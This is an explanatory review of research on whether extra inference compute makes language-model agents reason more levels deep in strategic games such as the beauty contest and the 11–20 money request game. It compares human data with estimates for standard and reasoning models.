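# Does More Inference Compute Make Language-Model Agents Reason Deeper About Each Other?

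## Levels of strategic reasoning and what inference compute is

Strategic reasoning is choosing an action by predicting what other people will do when they are also trying to predict what others will do. A bidder in a sealed auction does this, and so does an investor who buys a share because she expects others to want it next month. This reasoning can continue indefinitely because one player's best move depends on what the other expects, which depends on what the other thinks the first player expects. Since the 1990s, economists have used simple number games to measure how many of these steps people take. Most take one or two, and few take more than three.

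Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same games. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to choose actions, such as bids in an auction or offers in a negotiation. Whoever runs the agent can set how much computation it uses before each action, and researchers have begun to test whether agents reason more deeply about each other when they use more computation.

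### The two-thirds beauty contest

The best-known of these games takes its name from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest. A good competitor ignores her own taste and asks what the average reader will pick, or what the average reader expects the average reader to pick. Keynes believed that some people "practice the fourth, fifth, and higher degrees" (quoted in Camerer, Ho and Chong, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, 2004).

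In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran a laboratory version of the game that used numbers instead of faces. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' choices. The player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it.

A player who does not reason about the others might name any number, and numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100 average 50. The level-0 anchor, the action assumed for such a player, is therefore 50. A player who expects an average of 50 should name two-thirds of it, 33.3. This is her best response, the action with the highest payoff given what she expects the others to do. (Her own number also lowers the average slightly, but this hardly matters in a group of fifteen or more.) If she expects everyone else to name 33.3, her best response is 22.2. The next steps give 14.8 and 9.9, and after n steps the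 number is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 without reaching it.

The process would stop at 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the only one in this game is for everyone to name 0. If any player names a positive number, the highest number named must be above two-thirds of the average, so whoever named it could improve her chances by naming a lower number.

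Players can also reach 0 by starting from 100. Two-thirds of an average can never exceed 66.7, so a sensible player rules out everything above that. If she trusts the others to do the same, she rules out everything above 44.4, and so on. Nagel distinguished this reasoning from reasoning that starts at 50 by running some sessions with a multiplier of 4/3. Elimination from 100 then leaves a player at 100, while one step up from 50 leads to 66.7, close to the median first choice of 66.

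Level-k reasoning turns the sequence that starts at 50 into a model of play in which a level-k player best-responds to level-(k-1) players, starting from level 0. Each player believes that all the others are exactly one level below her. Camerer and his co-authors relaxed this assumption in their cognitive hierarchy model, where each player best-responds to a mix of all lower levels. They assume that the share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, where the only parameter, tau (τ), is the average number of steps. A player at step k knows the relative shares of the types below her but doesn't consider that others might be at her own step or higher.

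The difference affects what extra thinking can achieve. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, calculate that with tau at 1.5, a step-2 player faces a mix of 40% step-0 and 60% step-1 players. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names 26.7, where a level-2 player would name 22.2. The same calculation gives 23.9 at step 3 and 22.8 at step 4, and with more steps her choice settles near 22.3. Camerer and colleagues make the general point that once k is large, one more step changes neither a player's beliefs nor her choice, so she gains nothing by thinking harder.

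### The 11–20 money request game

The beauty contest has some drawbacks as a measure of strategic reasoning. A player may know the equilibrium from a textbook, and slight doubts about the other players change her best number. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a two-player game to avoid both problems. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels.

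The anchor is 20, the largest sum and the natural request for someone who ignores the other player. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39 shekels. The best response to 19 is 18, and each further level lowers the request by another shekel. A level-2 player does not need to be certain that the other player will ask for 19, because 18 is her best request as long as she thinks that more than 52.5% of players will do so.

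| Level | Two-thirds beauty contest | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 17 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 16 |
| Further levels | towards 0 | down to 11, then back to 20 |

Nobody can undercut a request for 11, so the best response to it is 20, and the levels cycle. This means no single request is an equilibrium. In the Nash equilibrium, players randomise, asking for 15 or 16 half of the time, for 20 only 5% of the time, and never for less than 15.

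### How deep people go

Nagel ran her two-thirds sessions with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. The first-round average was 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and almost half of the choices were near 33.3 or 22.2. At most a tenth corresponded to three or more steps of reasoning. Players who stopped early played reasonably well, because the best choice given the others' numbers was about 25, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

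Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In the two-thirds sessions, the median choice fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two, so choices fell because the starting point was lower rather than because players reasoned more deeply. Nagel attributed the change to players adjusting to their own result from the previous round.

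Contests in three publications in 1997 provide some evidence on whether people reason deeper with more time and a better prize. Nearly 7,900 readers of the *Financial Times*, the Spanish daily *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* entered these two-thirds contests, with one to two weeks to reply. The *Financial Times* offered two business-class tickets to New York or Chicago. The averages were 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1, and the winning numbers were between 13 and 17. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared these entries with those from laboratory and classroom contests and estimated what share of each group was at each level. They counted scattered choices that fitted no other level as level 0.

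| Group | Players | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Students in class, 5 minutes | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Students at home, 1 week | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Economists and game theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |

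The choices cluster at the same numbers in every group, but the share of players choosing each number depends heavily on who is playing. People reason one, two or perhaps three steps, or else go straight to the end. Hardly anyone stops at a fourth or fifth step.

The two middle student groups are the most informative about effort because both came from second-year economics courses at one Barcelona university. Nagel and colleagues suggest that time raises the share of equilibrium choices, since some of the students with a week chose 0 and none of the laboratory students at Bonn did. But in their estimates for Barcelona, the students with a week were less often at the equilibrium than those with five minutes, and four times as often at level 3, near the numbers that won the newspaper contests. The groups are small and the students were free to talk to each other, so this is only a hint that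 extra time helped them choose numbers likely to win more than it deepened their recursion.

Of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who played the 11–20 game, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The remaining fifth asked for less, and those who explained their choices mostly described guesses. Only one student described a fourth step of reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy model gives similar results, with a tau of 2.36 for these students and a median tau of 1.61 across 24 sets of beauty-contest data.

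### What inference compute is

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Most inference compute goes into the tokens the model generates before it commits to an action. Those tokens also serve as working notes, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next token. For example, once it has written "33.3", taking two-thirds of that number is a small further calculation.

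Users can get more inference compute in several ways. One is to pick a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Kader and Lee trace this ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful outputs, and they contrast it with merely asking a standard model to think step by step. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, with values such as low and high, that changes how much the same model may reason before answering. Changing the effort setting is a cleaner experiment than switching from a standard model to a reasoning model, because those two models differ in their training as well as in the number of tokens they write.

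Repeated sampling uses extra compute to have the model answer the same question many times, and a program then picks the most common answer or the best one. Researchers often collect a hundred answers from a model for a different purpose, to see how its choices vary, as they would with a hundred human subjects. This doesn't increase the amount of reasoning behind each answer.

Finally, a recursion prompt makes a model simulate the opponent's reasoning level by level before it acts. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which a program calls the model once for each opponent to predict that opponent's move, then calls it again to choose a reply. To go one layer deeper, the model must first predict what each opponent predicts. In a five-player game, the procedure as written takes five calls for one layer of prediction and 21 for two.

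### What extra compute could change

Researchers disagree about why people stop after two or three steps, and the answer affects how deeply we should expect language-model agents to reason. People may stop because thinking is tiring. Camerer and colleagues point to the limits of working memory, and some economists model depth as a trade-off between the value of another step and the mental effort it takes. If they are right, agents might go much deeper than people, because a step in the beauty contest is a single multiplication, which a model can write out in a few dozen tokens for a fraction of a cent.

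Arad and Rubinstein doubt that difficulty keeps people from reasoning further, at least in their game, where each further step means subtracting one. They also tested whether the lost shekels deterred people, using a variant in which every request below 20 carried the same cost, and 84% of players still stayed within three steps. They think people stop because they do not believe that others go further. An agent with the same belief would also stop there, however many tokens it could use.

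Kader and Lee list trading, supply chains and negotiation among the tasks in which agents must anticipate one another, and they warn that people with better models may be able to exploit people with less sophisticated ones. Deeper reasoning does not guarantee a better result, however. In Nagel's first rounds, the best number was about 25, and a choice of 0 would have lost.

Extra compute could affect four things. The most basic is the number of steps a model can carry out without error. Another is the depth it chooses to act on, which may be far smaller. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had described the whole path to 0, and 29 of those readers then deliberately named a higher number, judging that the others had not done all the steps.

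That judgement is a separate skill, reading the opponent, and people can improve at it without reasoning through more levels. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants reported trying the game on friends, relatives or school classes before they replied. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of entrants overall. The winning numbers in all three contests fell in that range.

In repeated games, players can also show learning awareness, which means choosing an action by considering how experience will change the other player's behaviour. A few of Nagel's players seem to have done this. In the sessions with a multiplier of 4/3, where the chosen numbers rise towards 100, some did not give the obvious reply and wrote that they were trying to bring the average back down.

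## Reading depth from a chosen action

Researchers infer an agent's level from the action it chose, and sometimes from the text it wrote beforehand, because they can't observe its reasoning steps directly. An agent's effective depth is the number of best-response steps that its chosen action corresponds to.

In the beauty contest, finding it takes one line of algebra. Solving x = 50 × pᵏ for k, where p is the multiplier on the average and ln is the natural logarithm, gives

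k = ln(x/50) / ln(p)

With p = 2/3, a guess of 37 gives a level of about 0.7, and a guess of 18 gives about 2.5. A guess of 0 has no finite level, because no finite number of steps down from 50 reaches it. A guess above 50 gives a negative level.

Players reason in whole steps, so a fractional depth usually means that the player expected a different average from the one the formula assumes. A player should name 18 if she expects an average of 27, which is about what she would see if half the others were at level 1 and half at level 2. A player who names 37 may have taken one full step from an expected average of 55.5. Nagel's method of counting from the previous round's average also changes the result. A guess of 18 is only about 1.8 steps below an average of 36.7.

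The scale is also uneven. Lowering a guess from 33 to 32 adds less than a tenth of a level, while lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 1.7 levels. A few very low guesses can therefore dominate an average of depths, and a single 0 makes it infinite. Averaging the guesses before converting them to a depth causes a different error. If half the players name 50 and half name 22.2, their average depth is 1, but their average guess of 36.1 converts to a depth of 0.8.

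### Fitting levels to many choices

To avoid these problems, researchers often collect many choices and find the mix of levels that makes those choices most likely. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14,400 choices from six language models playing fifteen two-player games against each other.

In their level-k version, a level-0 player picks an action at random, and players at higher levels sometimes make an error and pick something other than their best response. If αₖ is the share of players at level k and Pₖ(a) is the probability that such a player picks action a, the whole group picks it with probability

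P(a) = α₀P₀(a) + α₁P₁(a) + α₂P₂(a) + …

A program then searches for the shares and error rates that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Researchers calculate the average level from the fitted shares. When they apply this method to one language model, the "group" is the set of that model's answers.

The cognitive hierarchy version replaces the separate shares with the Poisson formula, so the program estimates only tau. With tau at 1.5, for example, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and the rest take more. The program predicts choices for each candidate value of tau and keeps the value that fits best. Estimating one parameter takes less data than estimating a list of shares, but the formula cannot describe a group that splits between one step and the equilibrium, as some groups of economists do.

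The two versions can give different estimates from the same choices. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had an average level of 1.13 in the level-k fit, the highest of the six models, but 0.75 in the Poisson fit, well below two of the others. A difference of a few tenths of a level is therefore weak evidence that one model or setting produces deeper reasoning than another.

Both versions also treat errors crudely. In the level-k version, a player who errs is as likely to pick a terrible action as one that is nearly best, and in the Poisson version, players above level 0 never err. A quantal response model makes errors less likely the more they lower the player's expected payoff. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λU), where U is its expected payoff and λ (lambda) measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs. In the 11–20 game, a player who expects her opponent to ask for 20 earns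 39 by asking for 19 and at most 20 by asking for anything else. She asks for 19 about 54% of the time if λ is 0.1, and 99% of the time if λ is 0.3.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined this rule with Poisson levels in a model called truncated quantal response equilibrium. A player at level k has precision λₖ = γk, where γ (gamma) measures how strongly choices in that game respond to payoffs. They fitted tau and gamma to 30 choices per game for each of 22 language models. Some of the scatter in answers can then be explained by noise or a feature of the game instead of a mixture of depths. But the method assumes that deeper players are also more consistent, so a language model that repeats itself more reliably may appear to reason deeper.

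Their estimates also seem to have a ceiling. In each of two games where players are unsure of the opponent's type, six of the 22 models received exactly the same tau, 4.225, probably because they chose the best action nearly every time. If players at every level above 0 would choose the same action, 30 identical choices put no upper limit on tau, and the fitted value mostly reflects where the program stopped searching.

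Estimates for a single model also vary widely between games. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a tau of 4.7 in one zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and 0.1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma-type game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. Tau is fitted on the assumption that players care only about their own payoff, so a model that cooperates out of concern for the other player would get a low tau, however many steps it had considered.

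### When different depths lead to the same action

No fitting method can separate two levels that predict the same action. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an extreme case, because players at every level from 1 up defect. In the original 11–20 game, the predicted request returns to 20 at level 10, so a player who requests 20 may have reasoned ten steps or not thought about the opponent at all.

The overlap can start much earlier. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point to the negotiation game from *K-Level Reasoning*, in which two agents divide a pool of items. In a one-shot version, each agent claims some items, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pool. If a level-0 agent claims six of ten identical items, a level-1 agent claims the remaining four. A level-2 agent expects the other agent to claim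 four, so it claims six, the same as the level-0 agent.

In a cognitive hierarchy, players at different steps can choose the same action even where players at different levels of level-k reasoning would not. If tau is 1.5 in the 11–20 game and step-0 players ask for 20, a step-2 player asks for 18. A step-3 player expects 28% of the others to ask for 20, 41% to ask for 19 and 31% to ask for 18. She would earn 26.3 shekels on average by asking for 18 and only 23.2 by asking for 17, so she also asks for 18.

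Zhang and Sarkar turn the problem into a condition on games. Let a(k) be the action of a level-k player. A game is distinguishable up to depth K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

K is the highest level for which no two levels up to K choose the same action. In a game with a finite number of actions, the choices must eventually repeat, so K is finite. It is 9 in the original 11–20 game. In the beauty contest, K has no limit when players can name any fraction, but if choices are rounded to whole numbers, levels 9, 10 and 11 all choose 1.

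When language models appear to stop at a certain depth, the limit may come from the games as much as from the models. Liu and colleagues allowed for levels 0 to 3 because adding another level hardly improved the fit. But some of their games offer only two actions, so some of the higher levels must lead to the same action.

Zhang and Sarkar built a game, Ring 11–20, to separate the levels up to 9. Five players sit in a ring. Each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player earns 10 extra points if her number is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's, and 3 extra points if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's.

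A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be at level k−1 and so to choose the same number, c. She has three options worth comparing:

- c − 3 earns the larger bonus and pays c + 7 in total.
- c + 7 earns the smaller bonus and pays c + 10, but she can choose it only if c is 13 or less.
- 20 without a bonus pays 20.

If c is 14 or more, c + 7 is out of range and c − 3 pays at least 21, so she goes down by 3. If c is 11, 12 or 13, c + 7 pays 21 to 23, more than the other two options, so she goes up by 7. These rules give the whole sequence, starting from 20.

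| Level | Expects neighbours to choose | Chooses | Payoff if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

All ten numbers from 11 to 20 appear once before the sequence returns to 20. The upward jumps are there to detect extrapolation. In most level-k games, each step changes the action by the same amount or proportion, so an agent can work out the first step and extrapolate to the ninth without considering what anyone expects. In Ring 11–20, an agent that keeps subtracting 3 goes from 11 to 8, 5 and 2, which match no level.

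Even in a distinguishable game, a chosen action may not reveal an agent's depth. Ten of the 20 numbers match some level, so an agent that chooses at random will appear to have a depth half the time. The researcher must also know what action the agent expects from a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar dealt with this by describing the level-0 player in the prompt and telling the model its opponent's level. Their main test therefore measures whether a model can reach a required depth, not what depth it would choose unprompted.

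### When a model may remember the answer

Language models' training data probably includes decades of papers on the beauty contest and the 11–20 game. In the beauty contest, a model that answers 0 may be repeating the textbook equilibrium, and one that answers 20 may be repeating what earlier experiments found to be a good guess. Either answer would produce a depth estimate even if the model did none of the reasoning that the estimate is supposed to measure.

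One way to check is to use unpublished games. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, made new zero-sum games by filling payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, for the equilibrium probabilities of both players' actions. The model had four attempts at each game and succeeded if its best attempt was close enough to equilibrium, measured by how much the players could still gain by deviating.

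The model succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A simple rule that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. The model did worse after seeing three solved examples, and its success rate in the smallest games fell to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model recalls solutions to familiar games rather than computing them. They say it has perfect accuracy on textbook games, but they tabulate scores only for random ones.

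Training the model on correct solutions to games with two and three actions reduced the failure. It then solved 61% of games with five actions, and most three-action games that the researchers had enlarged to twelve by adding options no sensible player would pick.

However, we can learn little about inference compute from these results, because the model had to return its probabilities in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. The results also measure closeness to equilibrium rather than depth of reasoning. They do show that success in a famous game is poor evidence of the ability to analyse a new one.

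In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had models play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, sometimes with renamed actions and sometimes with different payoffs. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the actions kept their names but mutual cooperation became the best outcome for each player, so defecting was no longer always the best choice.

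Changing the names had little effect on stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, but made the older Mistral Large less consistent. Many models also adapted to the new Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by cooperating, though some did so late.

Rock-paper-scissors was harder. The researchers tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper. Scissors becomes more valuable because it beats paper, which now wins more points against rock. In equilibrium, players choose scissors three-fifths of the time and rock and paper one-fifth each. Many models kept choosing each action about a third of the time, as they would in the ordinary game. An opponent who always chose paper would win an average of two-thirds of a point per round against such a player. When the researchers changed both the names and the payoffs, several models, including some with extended thinking, needed almost the whole game to learn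 to counter their opponent.

Zhang and Sarkar cite this study as showing that models keep playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium changes. Many models did this in rock-paper-scissors, but the stronger models mostly adapted, so the claim overstates the results as a whole.

Some strategic skill also seems to carry over to new games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports a tournament in which twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 computer-generated games. Newer and larger models generally did better, particularly those capable of extended reasoning. Because the games did not exist when the models were trained, the models could not have memorised solutions to them. Winning matches does not measure depth either, but the ranking would be hard to explain if models only recalled answers.

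The practical remedy for depth estimates is to change the game's numbers while keeping a distinct action for each level. Zhang and Sarkar did this to the 11–20 game. Players in their version request 50 to 70 points and earn a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for requesting 1 less. The levels then run 70, 68, 66 and so on, reaching 50 at level 10, so the published answers of 17 and 18 no longer apply.

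### Stated depth and effective depth

A second way to estimate depth is to count the best-response steps an agent writes out in its visible reasoning. This count is its stated depth, which can be higher or lower than its effective depth. For instance, the *Spektrum* readers who described the path to 0 but named a higher number had a greater stated depth than effective depth.

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) divides strategic thinking into forming beliefs about others, evaluating possible actions, and choosing an action based on those beliefs. A model can describe its opponent correctly and still misjudge its options or choose badly between them.

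To compare the two depths, Zhang and Sarkar had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each model's written reasoning and extract the action that model expected from its opponent. This judge did not see the opponent's level or the model's final action. In the modified 11–20 game, a model that expects a level-5 opponent to ask for 60 has a stated depth of 6. Its effective depth is also 6 if it then asks for 58, but 0 if it asks for 70.

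The two measures agreed closely when the prompt gave the opponent's level. They differed in some trials where the models instead saw 30 of the opponent's past choices. Against a level-9 opponent, who mostly asks for 52, the level-10 reply is 50. The models usually identified the opponent correctly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as falling back to level 0.

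The choice was sensible, because a request for 70 earns 70 points for certain, while a request for 50 earns about 68 on average. The average is that low because the researchers added noise to the opponent's past choices, and under their formula a level-9 opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. A model that understood its opponent perfectly could therefore choose 70 and be scored at an effective depth of 0.

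Even when stated and effective depth agree, the written steps may not have produced the action. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which models relied on information they left out of their explanations, or wrote explanations for answers they had already chosen. A model could recall that 58 is the right request and then write steps that lead to it. Testing for this would require changing the written steps and checking whether the action changes too. Zhang and Sarkar tested only for consistency, and they note that their figures probably overstate it because they had to exclude trials in which the reasoning was too confused to assign a depth.

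## Reasoning models compared with standard models

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most experiments on language models in strategic games have used standard models with only a prompt. Reasoning models became available only in late 2024. Researchers have since had both kinds of model play the same games and compared their estimated levels of reasoning.

### Standard models that answer at once

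CHBench gives a rough idea of how deeply standard models reason with almost no inference compute. Liu and colleagues tested six models, all standard, and prompted them to reply with only a single number. In the level-k fit, they found average levels between 0.66 and 1.13, or about one step of reasoning.

They also tested the models with two kinds of extra context. In one, each model discussed the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model, before playing. The pair exchanged two questions and answers of at most 50 words each. In the other, the prompt listed the moves and payoffs from all earlier rounds of the 30-round game.

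| Model | Answers at once | After talking to an adviser | With a record of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 |

The conversations used more tokens, yet the estimated level fell in five of the six models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models followed their advisers' suggestions to cooperate. If so, the drop may reflect a change in the models' preferences rather than in their depth of reasoning, because cooperative choices lower the estimate. The record of past rounds raised every model's level, but it also let a model simply respond to the opponent's last few moves, which takes only one step of reasoning.

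### Six models in three games

Kader and Lee compared three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models (OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). They first checked that the models understood the rules and could name the best response when told what the other players had chosen. They then collected 100 independent answers from each model in each version of the beauty contest and in the 11–20 game.

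In the standard beauty contest, with eleven players and a multiplier of two-thirds, the reasoning models averaged one to two levels above the standard ones in the level-k fit. Kader and Lee then changed one feature of the contest at a time. The table gives their estimates of tau for all three games, along with figures for people from earlier experiments.

| Game | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | o1-preview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
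|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 2/3 of average | 2.39 | 2.87 | 0.86 | 4.42 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 0.00 |
| Contest, 1/2 of average | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 2.52 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1.08 |
| Contest, 4/3 of average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Contest, two players | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 7.09 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| Contest, group size not given | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 3.43 | 2.15 | 2.22 | 3.01 |
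| Contest, 2/3 of median | 1.09 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Guessing game | – | 0.69 | – | 2.84 | 1.94 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 11–20 game | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The reasoning models have higher estimates in most rows, and o1-preview is usually well ahead. The difference is less clear in the standard contest, where GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about level with Gemini 2.0 Thinking. Some estimates are also unstable. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4's tau of 4.00 runs from 0 to 4.23.

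Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models often match or exceed people, but the human figures for the contest are a weak benchmark. They estimate a tau of 0 for people in the standard contest, although almost half of Nagel's players chose numbers near levels 1 and 2. Their estimate rises to 3.01 when the instructions leave out the group size. A model can therefore look better or worse than people depending on which version of the contest a reader uses for the comparison.

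The highest estimate in the table, 7.09 for o1-preview in the two-player contest, probably does not reflect seven steps of reasoning. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. If one player names 30 and the other 60, for example, the target is 30. A player who names 0 therefore can't lose, and she can work this out without predicting her opponent's choice.

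The multiplier of 4/3 had the opposite effect, and five of the six models had a tau of 0. With this multiplier, the numbers rise towards 100. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen contests in which the numbers fall, since those dominate the literature. That explanation is plausible but untested. They also note that an earlier study estimated a tau of 0 for people with a multiplier of 1.3. Inability to multiply does not explain the result, because each step still takes one multiplication.

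The models did better when they could see the results of earlier rounds. Kader and Lee had groups of eleven copies of the same model play ten rounds, and announced the average and the target after each one. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended close to the equilibrium, whether it was 0 or 100, and the reasoning models usually arrived sooner. As with Nagel's students, this convergence does not require deeper reasoning in each round.

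### The guessing game and the 11–20 game

The two-person guessing game is less well known than the beauty contest, so models have probably seen fewer worked solutions. Each player names a number within her own range and tries to match her own multiple of the other player's number. If she misses this target by d, she earns

max(0, 200 − d) + max(0, 100 − d/10)

points, which gives her 300 for a perfect guess.

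Suppose player 1 can choose from 100 to 900 and aims for half of player 2's number, while player 2 can choose from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times player 1's number. Level-0 players choose at random, so their averages are the midpoints, 500 and 300. At level 1, player 1 chooses half of 300, which is 150, and player 2 aims for 750 but can only choose 500. At level 2, player 1 chooses half of 500, which is 250. Her choices at levels 3, 4 and 5 are 112.5, 187.5 and 100, which is the equilibrium. The sequence goes up and down, so a model can't find the later levels by repeating its first step.

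Two of the three standard models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, could not play this game. When Kader and Lee told them the other player's number and asked for the best response, both were wrong nearly every time, so the researchers dropped them. That left Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the only standard model. The reasoning models have an advantage here, but it is in carrying out a single step of reasoning rather than in choosing how many steps to take.

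The remaining four models each played each of 16 versions of the game 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly chose level-0 and level-1 numbers, and only the reasoning models chose the equilibrium often. o1-preview did so more often than the human players in 12 of the 16 versions, Claude Sonnet 4 in ten and Gemini 2.0 Thinking in four. The estimates of tau are less decisive, because only o1-preview's confidence interval lies entirely above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

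In the 11–20 game, the reasoning models lost most of their advantage. All six models could name the best response to a known request, but in the level-k fit only Gemini 2.0 Thinking matched people, who are mostly at levels 2 and 3. The others rarely went beyond level 1, and many of o1-preview's and Claude Sonnet 4's choices counted as random or level 0.

Tau depends heavily on the fitting method. Gemini 2.0 Thinking has a tau of only 1.00 despite its high levels, because its answers formed several separate peaks, which a Poisson distribution cannot reproduce. The human figure also depends on the method. The earlier estimate was 2.36, but Kader and Lee estimate 3.14 for the same students.

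A model can calculate the equilibrium in both the beauty contest and the guessing game, but the 11–20 game has no single number to converge on, so a good choice depends on judging how far the opponent will reason. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which reasoning models find the equilibrium of clearly defined games but struggle when they must infer what another player is thinking.

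### Twenty-two models in thirteen games

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared many more models, 22 in total, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the conference version of their study. Eleven were reasoning models: o1-preview, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, QwQ-32B and six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning (distillation). The standard models ranged from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B to IBM's Granite MoE, with only 3 billion parameters.

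The 13 games were small payoff tables:

- three competitive games, in which the players' interests conflict
- three cooperation games, in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone earns nothing
- three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma
- one game in which the model moves first
- two games in which the players don't know which payoff table applies
- one signalling game, in which one player has to infer the true payoffs.

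The researchers estimated tau separately for each game with their truncated quantal response model.

o3-mini had the highest tau, alone or tied, in seven games, o1-preview in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. At least one of these three reasoning models led or tied for the lead in all but two games. QwQ-32B led in one of those, a competitive game with low stakes, and Granite MoE, the smallest standard model, led in the other, the basic Prisoner's Dilemma.

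To find out why the three leading models did well in different games, Jia and colleagues examined their reasoning in one competitive game, one cooperation game and one Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the texts were only summaries of a model's reasoning. The researchers classified each text without knowing which model had produced it.

o1-preview nearly always used a worst-case rule. It found the lowest payoff each action could give and chose the action for which that payoff was highest. o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and replied to it, but sometimes fell back on the worst-case rule. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that the opponent would pursue its own payoff and rarely considered that it might act to cause harm.

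These descriptions make it unclear what tau measures in such games. In the basic competitive game, o1-preview had the highest tau of all the models, 4.74, using a rule that doesn't require predicting what the opponent will do. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about the opponent's preferences, but its tau was 0.08.

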